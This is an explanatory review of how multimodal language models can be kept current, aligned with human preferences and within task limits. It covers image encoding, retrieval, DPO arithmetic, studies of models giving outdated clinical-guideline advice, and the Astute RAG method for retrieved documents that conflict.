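# Robust and controllable multimodal large language models: current knowledge, human preferences and task constraints

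## What a reliable multimodal model has to do

A multimodal large language model takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as input along with text, and answers in text. For example, a doctor can give one a chest X-ray and a question and get a written answer. Developers are building these models into systems for healthcare, finance and law, where a wrong answer can injure someone or break a rule.

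In the November 2024 research statement *From Risks to Resilience*, Fei Wang imagines a medical assistant that fails by giving outdated vaccine recommendations, letting socioeconomic factors sway a diagnosis, or suggesting prescription drugs without authorisation.

These failures have different causes. The vaccine advice may have been correct when the model's training ended, but a health authority then changed the schedule. Newer information would fix this. In the skewed diagnosis, the model gives weight to something it should ignore, a habit it learned from the text and human judgements in its training. This may happen even when the model isn't missing any facts. The prescribed drug might be the right one, but nobody gave the assistant permission to suggest it. A reliable model therefore needs to have current knowledge, follow human preferences even though the data that record them are imperfect,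 and stay within limits on task, safety and authorisation.

Wang lists the failures and the requirements in the same order but doesn't argue that they match one to one, and the diagnosis case fits least well. Doctors sometimes have good reason to ask about a patient's housing or job (damp walls matter for asthma), so how much weight to give these facts is partly a matter of judgement. But a hospital could also simply ban the use of income. The three requirements are best read as a way to sort methods, since each needs different techniques. Wang also warns that reliable parts don't necessarily make a reliable system. For example, a search component might return highly relevant text that doesn't fill the particular gap in the model's knowledge.

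### How an image gets into a language model

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up each token's vector, called its embedding. The model uses the whole sequence of vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. To add pictures, engineers need to turn pixels into vectors of the same length.

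Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built a model called LLaVA that does this with very little extra machinery. An image encoder, a network with earlier training on pictures, converts the image X into a set of feature vectors Z. A matrix W then converts those features into vectors H that have the same length as word embeddings:

H = W · Z

The language model receives H alongside the embeddings of the user's question. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same step in Qwen 2.5 VL, a later family of open models, where the patch vectors go into the model's context like any other token embeddings.

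*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the sizes for Gemma 3, another open model. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 patches. Averaging neighbouring patches shrinks the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model gets 256 visual tokens, each covering a square 56 pixels wide. On a chest X-ray, a faint nodule smaller than that shares a token with the tissue around it.

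Later designs are meant to lose less detail. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with the same three parts, but its projection is a small two-layer network that merges each 2 by 2 block of image features into one token, and the number of tokens varies with the size of the image. The model also adds features from three levels of the image encoder directly into the first three layers of the language model.

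After that, the model writes its answer one token at a time. If the answer consists of tokens x₁ to x_L, its probability is a product:

p(answer | image, question) = p(x₁ | image, question) × p(x₂ | image, question, x₁) × … × p(x_L | image, question, x₁ … x_L₋₁)

*CWCD* (2026) uses the same factorisation for radiology reports, predicting each word from the X-ray, the prompt and the report so far. No separate step compares the finished sentence with the X-ray. The X-ray is one of several inputs, and a model can end up ignoring it.

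The origin of the training data also matters here. Liu and colleagues first froze the encoder and the language model and trained only W, on 595,000 pairs of images and captions. Then they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions, descriptions and reasoning about images. Text-only GPT models wrote those examples from captions and the coordinates of objects in each picture, without access to the images that LLaVA was learning to discuss.

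### Why the knowledge stops at a date

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that it can predict a large collection of text, which runs up to a certain date. After training, answering questions does not change the weights, and whatever the model can state without a document (its parametric knowledge) comes from them. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) write in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* that such models "cannot easily expand or revise their memory".

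Training cutoff dates are public for many commercial models. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's specification page for that model, gives a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* lists May 2026 as the end of the training data and 24 July 2026 as the release date, so the data were about two months old at release. The page also lists 24 July 2027 as the earliest retirement date. A clinic that used the model until then would be relying on training data that ended fourteen months earlier.

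A model's training cutoff can overstate how recent its knowledge is. For one Claude model released in November 2025, Anthropic lists training data up to August of that year but reliable knowledge only up to May. A likely reason is that people keep writing about an event for months, so the data contains little about the last weeks before the cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists cutoffs for seven models, ranging from August 2023 to January 2026, so people using different Claude models can get answers based on information more than two years apart.

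Wang adds that a model can lack facts from before its cutoff date. Some are so rare in the training text that the model may never have memorised them. Others are private, such as a patient's records, and retraining on a newer copy of the internet wouldn't supply them.

### Retrieval: giving the model a document to read

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds missing information to the input without changing the model's weights. Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, and their system shows the basic steps.

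1. Index the collection. They took a copy of Wikipedia from December 2018, split it into 21 million passages of 100 words, and ran each passage through an encoder that returns a vector.
2. Embed the query. A second encoder turns the user's question into a vector of the same length.
3. Rank the passages. The system multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results (the inner product). Suppose the question has the vector (0.9, 0.1). A passage at (0.8, 0.2) scores 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and one at (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so the first ranks higher. Real vectors have hundreds of entries.
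4. Insert the best passages. Lewis and colleagues kept the top five or ten during training and joined their text to the question.
5. Generate the answer. The language model predicts tokens as before, now with the passages among its conditions.

In the original version, the generator processed each passage separately, and the system then averaged the predictions, giving more weight to passages with higher retrieval scores. Many current systems place several passages in one prompt instead.

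Retrieval suits the vaccine case because, when the schedule changes, the hospital can replace a document in the index and the next answer can draw on the new text without any retraining. OpenAI offers web search and file search as tools for GPT-6 Astra, so retrieval remains useful even for a model whose training cutoff is only months old.

*From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes that retrieval requires extra storage, and extra computation for every answer. It proposes training a separate memory module on what the retriever found, so that the system can reuse that information without searching again. However, knowledge in the trained module will presumably become outdated, just as it does in the main weights.

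Step 3 is also limited because the inner product measures only how closely a passage resembles the question, not whether the passage is true or when it was written. A withdrawn vaccine schedule and its replacement use nearly the same words and may well get nearly the same score. So someone has to maintain the collection, and the model has to handle retrieved text that is wrong.

### Learning from preferences

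None of this helps with the diagnosis that relied on a patient's income. Changing what the model gives weight to means changing how it responds, usually by training it on human judgements. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, divide the training of multimodal models into three phases: pre-training (mostly on captions), instruction tuning on example dialogues, and alignment with human preference. They reported in March 2025 that most multimodal models skipped the last phase.

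Preference training uses preference pairs, in which a labeller (a person or another model) has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that these comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

To learn from the pairs, one needs some account of where the labels come from. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, its reward, and that the chance of a labeller choosing response A over response B is

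p(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the scores are 2 and 1, A wins about 73% of the time. If they are 102 and 101, A still wins 73% of the time, because only the difference counts. The formula therefore expects some disagreement and treats it as noise. What it can't represent is a shared mistake. If most labellers favour answers that read too much into a patient's address, then those answers have the higher score, as far as the formula is concerned.

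The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate reward model to estimate r. It then trains the language model to maximise this estimated reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to skip the reward model with direct preference optimisation (DPO).

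Write π_ref(y|x) for the probability that the reference model gives to response y after prompt x. The model that best balances reward against drift has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

So the ideal model takes the reference model's probabilities and scales them up or down according to reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the results add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is far too expensive to be practical. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward:

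r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Bradley-Terry only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term β log Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is the probability of the labeller's choice, written entirely in terms of quantities that the two language models can supply. DPO trains the model, π_θ, to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one, the loss for one pair is

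L = −log σ( β × [ log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

For a multimodal model, the prompt x includes both the image and the question. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write it this way in *MDPO* and set β to 0.1.

To illustrate the loss with invented numbers, suppose the prompt is an X-ray of healthy lungs with the question "Does this show pneumonia?" The chosen response correctly answers no, and the rejected one describes an infection in the left lung. The probability of a whole response is the product of many token probabilities, so its natural logarithm is a fairly large negative number.

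| Response | Log-probability, reference model | Log-probability, trained model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (no pneumonia) | −42 | −40 | +2 |
| Rejected (pneumonia) | −40 | −46 | −6 |

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5, and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693. Later in training, with the figures in the table, the difference between the log-ratios is 2 − (−6) = 8. Multiplying by β gives 0.8, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, and the loss falls to 0.371. The correct answer is then about seven times as probable as under the reference model, and the false one about 1/400 as probable.

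The weight on each pair's gradient also changes. Rafailov and colleagues show that it equals σ applied to the rejected response's implied reward minus the chosen one's. In the example, this weight drops from 0.5 to 0.31, so a pair that the model already ranks correctly influences training less and less.

β decides how far the model may move. To predict the labeller's choice with 95% confidence, the difference between the log-ratios has to reach about 29 when β is 0.1, but only about 6 when β is 0.5. A low β therefore lets the trained model travel much further from its starting point. The loss has no separate penalty for drift; as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes, the comparison with the reference model does that work implicitly.

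The arithmetic shows two weaknesses in the loss. It depends on a difference, so it would also fall if both responses became less probable, as long as the rejected one dropped more. It also assumes the labels are correct. If "chosen" and "rejected" were swapped in the table, the same formula would train the model to report pneumonia in healthy lungs.

### Preferences, constraints and where a rule sits

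A response can satisfy a preference to varying degrees. One explanation can be slightly or much clearer than another, and a good response may give up some brevity to gain some accuracy. A constraint, such as "Suggest a prescription drug only to an authorised clinician", is a condition that a response or an action either meets or fails, however helpful a violation would be.

Treating a constraint as a very strong preference and training on it with DPO can make violations rarer, but it doesn't rule them out. In the formula for the ideal model, a finite reward can reduce a response's probability but not to zero, so any response that the reference model could give remains possible. Suppose a forbidden response appeared once in 100 answers before training, and labellers chose the permitted alternative over it 95% of the time. With β at 0.5, the ideal model would still give the forbidden response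 about 28 times in a million. With β at 0.1, the rate would be too small to matter. But both rates assume perfect training, and real training falls short of that and offers no guarantee for prompts unlike those in the data.

A more basic objection is that a single score allows trade-offs. A forbidden response can still score well if it is helpful enough to outweigh the violation, which is what a constraint is meant to prevent.

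Other limits are less clear-cut. A program can check whether a user's account has prescribing rights, but it is much harder to reduce the "safety" of medical advice to yes or no. In practice, somebody has to choose a threshold.

A rule can be learned, as a tendency in the model's weights to respond in some ways and avoid others, or external, in software around the model. Products often use both. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that training after the first phase aims to make Claude Sonnet 5.5 behave in line with a written constitution. The company also deploys the model with automated filters designed to detect and block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

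Even a precise rule can be learned rather than enforced externally. Wang describes a method in which deterministic verifiers, programs that decide whether an output meets a constraint, produce the training signal. The check is objective, but training on it still gives the model only a tendency to meet the constraint. The rule would be external if the same program checked each answer before the user received it.

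External rules are simplest when the model has to request an action. A model that calls a tool, such as a search engine or an ordering system, only writes out the request. OpenAI tells developers that their application executes the tool, which means the application can reject the request. An administrator's setting, which a prompt cannot change, can also block a tool. Anthropic's *Models overview* notes that a request that uses web search can fail if an administrator has switched it off for the organisation, even though the model supports it.

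The hospital could treat electronic prescriptions the same way, by having its ordering system reject any request that lacks a clinician's approval. That check would work even if the model's training had gone badly. It wouldn't catch a drug name the assistant mentions in conversation, unless another program also read the text. It also wouldn't help with the diagnosis, because a program that receives only the finished answer can't easily tell whether the patient's income influenced it.

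## Clinical guidelines that change after training

Medical societies and health authorities publish clinical practice guidelines for diagnosing and treating conditions, and revise them as evidence accumulates. Researchers have tested whether models give the current advice, both from memory and with the new guidance in the prompt. The tests used only text, though several of the models also accept images. Finding the right document for a medical image is a separate problem.

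### Answering from memory

In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) built their questions from the abstracts of systematic reviews published by Cochrane, an international organisation, between 2000 and January 2024. A systematic review gathers the studies on a medical question and gives an overall conclusion. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turned each review's objective into a question and labelled its conclusion as supported, refuted or not enough information. This produced MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 topics more than once, and the verdict had changed for 512 of them. Those 512 questions form a second set, MedChangeQA, and two annotators, one of them a physician, checked all its labels by hand.

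In 2011, for example, a review found too little evidence to decide whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 update concluded that they may reduce the risk. Conclusions can also become less certain. A 2014 review strongly supported giving probiotics to premature babies to prevent a severe bowel disease, but the 2023 version called for more large, high-quality trials. Mistral 24B, one of the eight models in the study, still endorsed the treatment and cited the 2014 review.

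Without documents to read, the models gave the outdated verdict on 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of the 512 questions. A model that picked one of the three labels at random would do so about 33% of the time, so these rates alone are not strong evidence of stale memory.

Vladika and colleagues marked the same answers against both the outdated verdicts and the latest ones. They used F1, a score out of 100 that drops when a model overuses a label or misses cases where it applies. Six of the eight models did better against the outdated verdicts, though only one by more than three points. Llama 3.3 did 7.4 points better against the latest ones. All the scores were between 26 and 37, so the models did poorly against both sets of verdicts.

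The models' explanations are better evidence of outdated memory. Vladika and colleagues read many of them and found that references to old research were the most common reason for a wrong label. But some wrong answers don't match the older verdict either. On preventive malaria drugs for people with sickle cell disease, the verdict changed from "not enough information" in 2006 to "supported" in 2019, but Llama 3.3's answer was "refuted".

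### Why older findings are more strongly encoded

On all 16,501 questions, the average score for every year after 2016 was lower than for any year before it. Vladika and colleagues put all the models' training cutoffs in 2023, so the cutoff can't explain a decline that began years earlier.

They attribute this to older findings appearing more often in the training data. Most developers don't publish that data, but OLMo 2's developers do. It comes from Dolma, an open corpus of around 3 trillion tokens, which contains the name of Cochrane's journal 144,493 times. The researchers searched Dolma for the title of each review and found that the mean and median number of mentions fell almost steadily from older reviews to newer ones. Older reviews have had more time to be mentioned in later papers, news stories and health websites, and each mention is another chance for the model to learn the finding.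 Those pages usually stay online after Cochrane revises the review.

This is plausible, but OLMo 2's own results don't fit it well. It gave the fewest outdated answers of the eight models and scored higher against the latest verdicts than against the old ones. A count of titles also doesn't show what the surrounding text concluded.

In an appendix, Vladika and colleagues tried a simple form of retrieval on five of the models. They searched PubMed, a database of medical publications, for each of the 512 questions and added the abstract of the first result to the prompt. F1 against the latest verdicts rose by 3.2 points for DeepSeek-V3 and by 16.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest of the five, with the others in between. The best score was still only 42.2. The first search result may be a different study or an old version of the right one, so this test can't show how much of the remaining error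 comes from poor search results and how much from models misreading the abstracts.

### Matching advice to a year

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested whether models know when a piece of medical advice applied. Doctors need to know this to judge past treatment decisions in a patient's records. The researchers linked guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 sequences, then used language models to extract and check 721 substantial differences between versions. Each difference became a multiple-choice question in their test, TempoMed-Bench. The options were the current advice, the earlier advice, two other plausible answers and "I don't know".

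One question describes a Korean woman who is 160 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, which gives her a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2. She has a waist of 87 cm, diabetes and a fatty liver. She isn't obese under the 2022 Korean guideline, where obesity starts at a BMI of 25. She has clinical obesity under the 2024 guideline, which also takes account of waist size or body fat, and of harm to the organs. The question specifies which year's guideline to use, and the correct answer depends on that.

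A model could also get such a question wrong by using another country's threshold. The usual American threshold is a BMI of 30, and *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) warns that models trained mainly on American medical text may default to American conventions.

GPT-5 chose the current advice 71% of the time and the earlier advice 15% of the time. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the figures were 54% and 27%. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, without a sharp drop at each model's cutoff. This agrees with what Vladika and colleagues found for Cochrane reviews.

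When the question named the older guideline instead, each model's accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its score on the current guideline. Guan and colleagues also asked some models whether they agreed with the old and the new advice for every year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old advice to the new at the right time in fewer than 4% of cases, and three smaller open models never did.

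Models remember older findings better but do badly on older guidelines. These results are compatible because they compare different things. If a topic's latest guideline dates from 2010, many years of text have repeated the same advice. Where a guideline has changed, the model must keep two versions apart and attach the right date to each. The wording of the answer options may also affect the results. In a published example about radiotherapy checklists, the current advice is the longest and most thorough option, so a model that knew neither guideline might choose it. If this is common, the test overstates how much models know about current advice and understates how much they remember of the old advice.

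Guan and colleagues then gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 agentic search through two biomedical systems, ToolUniverse and Biomni. In agentic search, the model chooses its own searches and reads the results before answering. With ToolUniverse, GPT-5 improved from 79.7% to 85.3% on current guidelines and from 37.7% to 51.9% on older ones. (The 79.7% is higher than the earlier 71%, possibly because the main test also included versions with the options reordered.) With Biomni, GPT-5 fell to 76.6% on current guidelines but rose to 43.6% on older ones. GPT-4.1 changed by less than four points in either direction. The largest gains were on older guidelines, where GPT-5 had been less accurate without search, but even the best combination got nearly half of those questions wrong.

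One failure involved follow-up after drug treatment for a gastrointestinal tumour. The agent found the correct Spanish guideline along with several other documents, and Guan and colleagues attribute the failure to conflict among these documents. But the published log shows only the guideline's abstract, which contains no follow-up schedule, so the model may never have seen the recommendation it needed.

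### With the new guidance in the prompt

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave models the relevant text so that they didn't have to search for it. Their test, ChronoEvo, starts from the 3,411 sequences that Guan and colleagues had assembled. GPT-5 checked which documents were revisions of earlier ones, and the researchers found 379 pairs with usable full text for both versions. GPT-5 then listed the changes in advice between the two versions. In a separate pass, it checked each change against both texts and rejected any they didn't support. This left 1,709 revisions, of which 541 add a recommendation and 73 replace one. Most of the others change a dose, a threshold, a procedure, the eligible patients or the strength of the advice.

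The test has three conditions:

- Closed-book: the model gets only the clinical topic.
- Prior-only: it also gets the old recommendation and its year.
- Full-evidence: it gets the old recommendation, supporting passages from the new guideline and the year of each, with a request to update the recommendation.

The main results all come from the full-evidence condition. GPT-5 graded each answer on three criteria. An answer recognises the revision if it reflects the general direction of the change, and is clinically correct if it agrees with the current advice. To incorporate the revision fully, it must include every clinically important part of the change.

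One of the revisions Guan and colleagues published, on rectal cancer patients who have treatment before surgery, shows how these grades can diverge. If doctors find no remaining tumour after the treatment, called a clinical complete response, they can monitor the patient instead of operating. This approach is known as watch-and-wait. A 2021 Spanish guideline reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. Under the 2025 version, doctors should present it as an option to anyone with a well-documented complete response, because the cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery.

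In an invented example, a model reads both versions and answers, "Watch-and-wait is now an accepted option after initial treatment for localised rectal cancer." The answer recognises that watch-and-wait has moved from trials into ordinary care, but it is clinically wrong because it omits the need for a complete response. A patient who still has a visible tumour would seem to qualify for skipping surgery. Another answer might say that doctors "may consider" watch-and-wait after a well-documented complete response. It identifies the right patients and the direction of the change, but its recommendation is weaker than the guideline's, so a grader could call it clinically correct but incomplete.

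Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models. The table gives six of them, with every figure a percentage of the 1,709 revisions.

| Model | Recognised | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4 | 74.0 | 50.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8 | 80.2 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1 | 82.6 | 60.4 |
| Phi-4 | 93.9 | 84.6 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0 | 91.6 | 77.9 |

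GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, recognised nearly every revision but fully incorporated only about three in four. Some gap between the two is unavoidable because full incorporation is by definition the harder standard, and an incomplete answer can still be safe. Clinical correctness probably matters more for patients, and GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were clinically incorrect in 8.4% of cases even when it was given the relevant passages. Size alone didn't close the gap between recognition and incorporation. Qwen3-32B has eight times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, but its gap was only 1.5 points smaller, which was not statistically significant.

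Retention of old advice appears to explain only a minority of the models' errors. Of Qwen3-4B's answers, 5.9% retained outdated advice and 4.5% mixed old and new, while 41.5% were incomplete. Most of the incomplete answers therefore got part of the new advice wrong, or left it out, without repeating the old. The models were also less likely to reproduce long recommendations in full. Zeng and colleagues had asked for concise answers, which may have encouraged the models to drop conditions.

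Replacements were the hardest kind of revision for Qwen3-4B. It recognised 94.5% of them but fully incorporated only 41.1% (30 out of 73), compared with 72.0% for recommendations that the new guideline removed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the old advice isn't fully displaced, but the recognition and incorporation rates would look the same if the model had only left out part of the replacement. The sample is small, and the overall differences between kinds of revision were not statistically significant.

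Prompting Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority helped a little. Outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, mixtures of old and new fell from 4.5% to 2.7%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, as one would expect if omissions were the main problem, since telling a model which text to trust doesn't tell it to include every condition.

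Such an instruction could also do harm if the supplied text is wrong. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI* describes two errors a model can make in a knowledge conflict, which here means a disagreement between the model's weights and the document. The model may stick to its outdated training, or it may defer too much to a flawed document. ChronoEvo supplies passages from the real updated guideline, so it can't measure the second error.

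### How far to trust the grading

GPT-5 extracted the revisions, verified them and graded the answers, so a mistake it tends to make could survive all three steps. As a check, Zeng and colleagues gave 300 answers to two physicians who couldn't see GPT-5's grades. The physicians agreed that 92.3% of the answers recognised the revision but only 52.0% fully incorporated it. They judged 144 answers incomplete. More than half of these were still acceptable, but 61 were clinically incorrect, so the missing details often mattered.

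GPT-5 was more lenient and rated 57.3% of the same answers as fully incorporated. It agreed with the physicians' final verdict on full incorporation in 85.3% of cases. The sample deliberately included extra replacements and other selected revisions, so its percentages don't apply to the whole test. The two physicians were an orthopaedic surgeon and a cardiac surgeon, but the guidelines cover many other specialties.

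When GPT-5.6 Sol regraded all of Qwen3-4B's answers, the gap between recognition and full incorporation was 31.4 points instead of 32.3. This supports the finding of a gap, but it is weaker support for the ranking of models, because both graders and the three highest-scoring models come from OpenAI, and the physicians' check didn't compare models.

### Retraining, editing or retrieval

Developers can also try to train the new guidance into the model. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on contrasts between current advice and the model's mistakes. They used the cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an American organisation.

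1. Take a current recommendation and ask the model whether it is correct.
2. If the model rejects it, ask what it would recommend instead. This answer is often outdated, but it needn't match any earlier guideline.
3. Record the current advice, the model's alternative and the clinical difference between them.
4. Have another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, turn the record into exam-style questions, with clinicians checking a sample.

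For some thyroid cancers that surgeons can't remove, for instance, the latest guideline favours immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment over the whole-body iodine scan that used to be routine. A useful training question requires the model to choose between immediate treatment and the scan for a particular patient.

Huang and colleagues compared four question formats. Extended matching, in which several patient cases share one list of possible answers, worked best. It requires the model to tell similar cases apart. The other formats (short answer, multiple selection and filling in a blank) present one case at a time. Giving the model the same number of cases in those formats took about 2.7 times as much training text and still produced lower scores.

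The study also compared fine-tuning with retrieval and editing as ways of updating the same model. For retrieval, it either added three passages to the prompt or used CARE, which trains the model to use passages in compressed form. Editing is meant to change individual facts without affecting anything else. AlphaEdit alters weights in a few layers of the network, while RECIPE leaves the weights unchanged and adds a few learned vectors to the input when a question matches a stored fact.

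Two benchmarks tested all the versions. SEER-Bench has 1,992 cases from a US cancer registry, and the model must work out a missing part of each patient's cancer stage. HealthBench Professional uses real conversations with clinicians and shows whether an update has damaged the model's general medical ability.

| Update | Correct stage (%) | Correct stage and reasoning (%) | General medical score |
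|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 50.7 | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, extended matching | 64.8 | 59.6 | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, other three formats | 61.5–62.7 | 50.9–55.1 | 0.237–0.253 |
| Retrieval, three passages | 59.6 | 47.2 | 0.177 |
| Retrieval, CARE | 60.0 | 52.0 | 0.195 |
| Editing, RECIPE | 63.8 | 49.2 | 0.099 |
| Editing, AlphaEdit | 57.9 | 48.0 | 0.087 |

The editing methods performed worst. RECIPE nearly matched the best fine-tuning result on the cancer stage, but its reasoning was worse than the unmodified model's, and both editing methods cut the general score by more than half. A hospital could hardly accept that loss in exchange for a few corrected facts.

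The evidence against retrieval is weaker than it looks, because the model was small, it received only three passages, and cancer guidelines may have been a distraction in conversations about other conditions. A better system would leave them out when they aren't relevant. Fine-tuning gave the model practice at cancer questions as well as new facts. Extended matching raised accuracy by 7.9 points on cases where the staging rules had changed often and by 6.3 points where they had changed less, so much of the improvement may have little to do with recent revisions.

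Tests also become outdated. Huang and colleagues tested their updated models on an older set of lung cancer questions, only 43.8% of which still agreed with the latest guideline. Every updated model scored below the original, so anyone relying on that test would have concluded that the updates had made the model worse.

Full retraining on newer text is the most expensive option, and it doesn't remove the old pages that made outdated findings so common in the data. Fine-tuning is cheaper but has to be repeated. The NCCN lung cancer guideline goes through four to six versions a year, so a hospital would need to train and test its model every two or three months. Retrieval needs no retraining, so it is still the more practical choice for advice that changes this often. But staff would need to check that the model's answers include the conditions attached to the new advice. Fine-tuning might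 help by teaching a model to carry over every condition from a document it has just read. Zeng and colleagues have set aside 1,367 revisions for this kind of training but haven't yet used them.

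## Astute RAG: answering when retrieved documents may be wrong

The ChronoEvo tests gave models genuine passages from the current guideline. A real search also returns pages that are outdated, irrelevant or inaccurate, and the model still has to answer.

In *Astute RAG*, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) measured how often incorrect retrieved documents cause errors and proposed a method that compares the retrieved passages with the model's own memory. Wang intends it for sources of unknown reliability. Wang has also worked on methods for verified sources, which make the model rely on the document.

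### How often search results help or harm

Wang and colleagues collected 1,042 questions with short answers from four public datasets. Natural Questions and TriviaQA cover general knowledge, BioASQ covers biomedicine, and PopQA covers obscure facts. For each question they ran a Google search and took one paragraph from each of the first ten websites they could open.

About 70% of these paragraphs didn't directly contain the correct answer, but many of those were about something else rather than false. The average question still had about three useful paragraphs.

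Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered every question with and without the paragraphs. In 19.2% of cases the two answers conflicted and one of them was correct. The answer from memory was correct in 47.4% of these conflicts, and the answer with retrieval in 52.6%. Retrieval therefore turned about 10% of answers from wrong to right and about 9% from right to wrong, so overall accuracy rose by only one point, from 54.5% to 55.5%. A system that always picked the correct answer when the two conflicted would have scored about 64.6%.

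Conflicts were most common when only one paragraph in ten contained the answer, and much rarer when none did. Wang and colleagues infer that when the web has little information about a question, the search returns irrelevant pages more often than wrong ones.

### How the method works

Astute RAG needs no training and no access to the model's weights. It consists of prompts:

1. Write down what the model remembers. The prompt asks for a short document that answers the question, or "I don't know" if the model is unsure. The main experiments allowed one such passage per question, and the model wrote 0.69 on average.
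2. Add this passage to the retrieved ones, and label each as coming from memory or from an external source.
3. Group the passages. The model merges those that agree into one summary, puts conflicting ones in separate groups and drops irrelevant ones. Each summary lists the passages behind it.
4. Propose an answer from each group, with a confidence score, and choose the best-supported one. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the grounds for this choice as the kind of source, confirmation across sources, frequency, thoroughness and the model's own confidence.

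A single prompt can cover steps 3 and 4, so the method takes two calls to the model and less than 5% more tokens than ordinary retrieval. Repeating step 3 improves accuracy a little more, with smaller gains each time.

In one published example, the question is who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model answered Zachary Levi without retrieval, but four retrieved passages named Jason Lee. It then assigned 95% confidence to Lee and 25% to Levi, and correctly answered Lee. In another example, about the best actor Oscar in the year of *Titanic*, the model had also generated an answer without retrieval, Jack Nicholson, and one retrieved passage supported it. Ordinary retrieval had produced no answer because most of the passages were irrelevant.

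### What it gained

Wang and colleagues compared Astute RAG with five other methods. The three strongest were InstructRAG, Self-Route and USC. InstructRAG has the model explain how the passages support its answer, Self-Route has the model choose between its memory and the passages, and USC generates several answers and picks the most consistent. USC uses about three times as many tokens as the others. The table gives accuracy in per cent over all four datasets.

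| Model | No retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | Best other method | Astute RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.5 | 55.5 | 58.8 (InstructRAG) | 61.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.3 | 53.7 | 57.6 (Self-Route) | 59.2 |
| Mistral-Large | 51.1 | 54.7 | 59.5 (USC) | 59.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 40.2 | 48.3 | 51.2 (Self-Route) | 51.3 |

Astute RAG came first overall with every model, but its lead over the best alternative was small with the two Mistral models. The paper reports relative gains over the best alternative of 6.85% for Claude and 4.13% for Gemini, but its figures give about 4.9% and 2.8%. On the biomedical questions, USC beat Astute RAG with three of the four models, and Self-Route beat it with the fourth, Mistral-Nemo. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle bad passages better without special prompts.

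Much of the improvement came from the simpler parts of the method. With Gemini, just adding the memory passage and filtering out irrelevant material raised accuracy from 53.7% to 57.9%. Grouping and comparing the passages added another 1.3 points. Removing the source labels lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

In a harder test, Wang and colleagues gave Claude questions from another benchmark, RGB, each with five passages that did not contain the answer. With ordinary retrieval, Claude scored more than 50 points lower than it did with no documents. Astute RAG came close to the no-document score, and the other methods scored far lower.

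The scoring counts a refusal as an error, so some of that 50-point loss may come from answers like the one in the *Titanic* example, where the model said nothing false. In a clinic, saying "I couldn't find this" is much safer than giving a wrong dose. The recovery also depends on the model already knowing the answer, and it won't know a vaccine schedule that changed after training.

### When agreement favours the old answer

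In an invented example, a health authority used to recommend the second dose of a vaccine at age four, but moved it to 18 months in 2026. A parent asks when a child should have the second dose. The model's memory passage gives age four, and so does a parenting website's page from 2021. The authority's current page gives 18 months.

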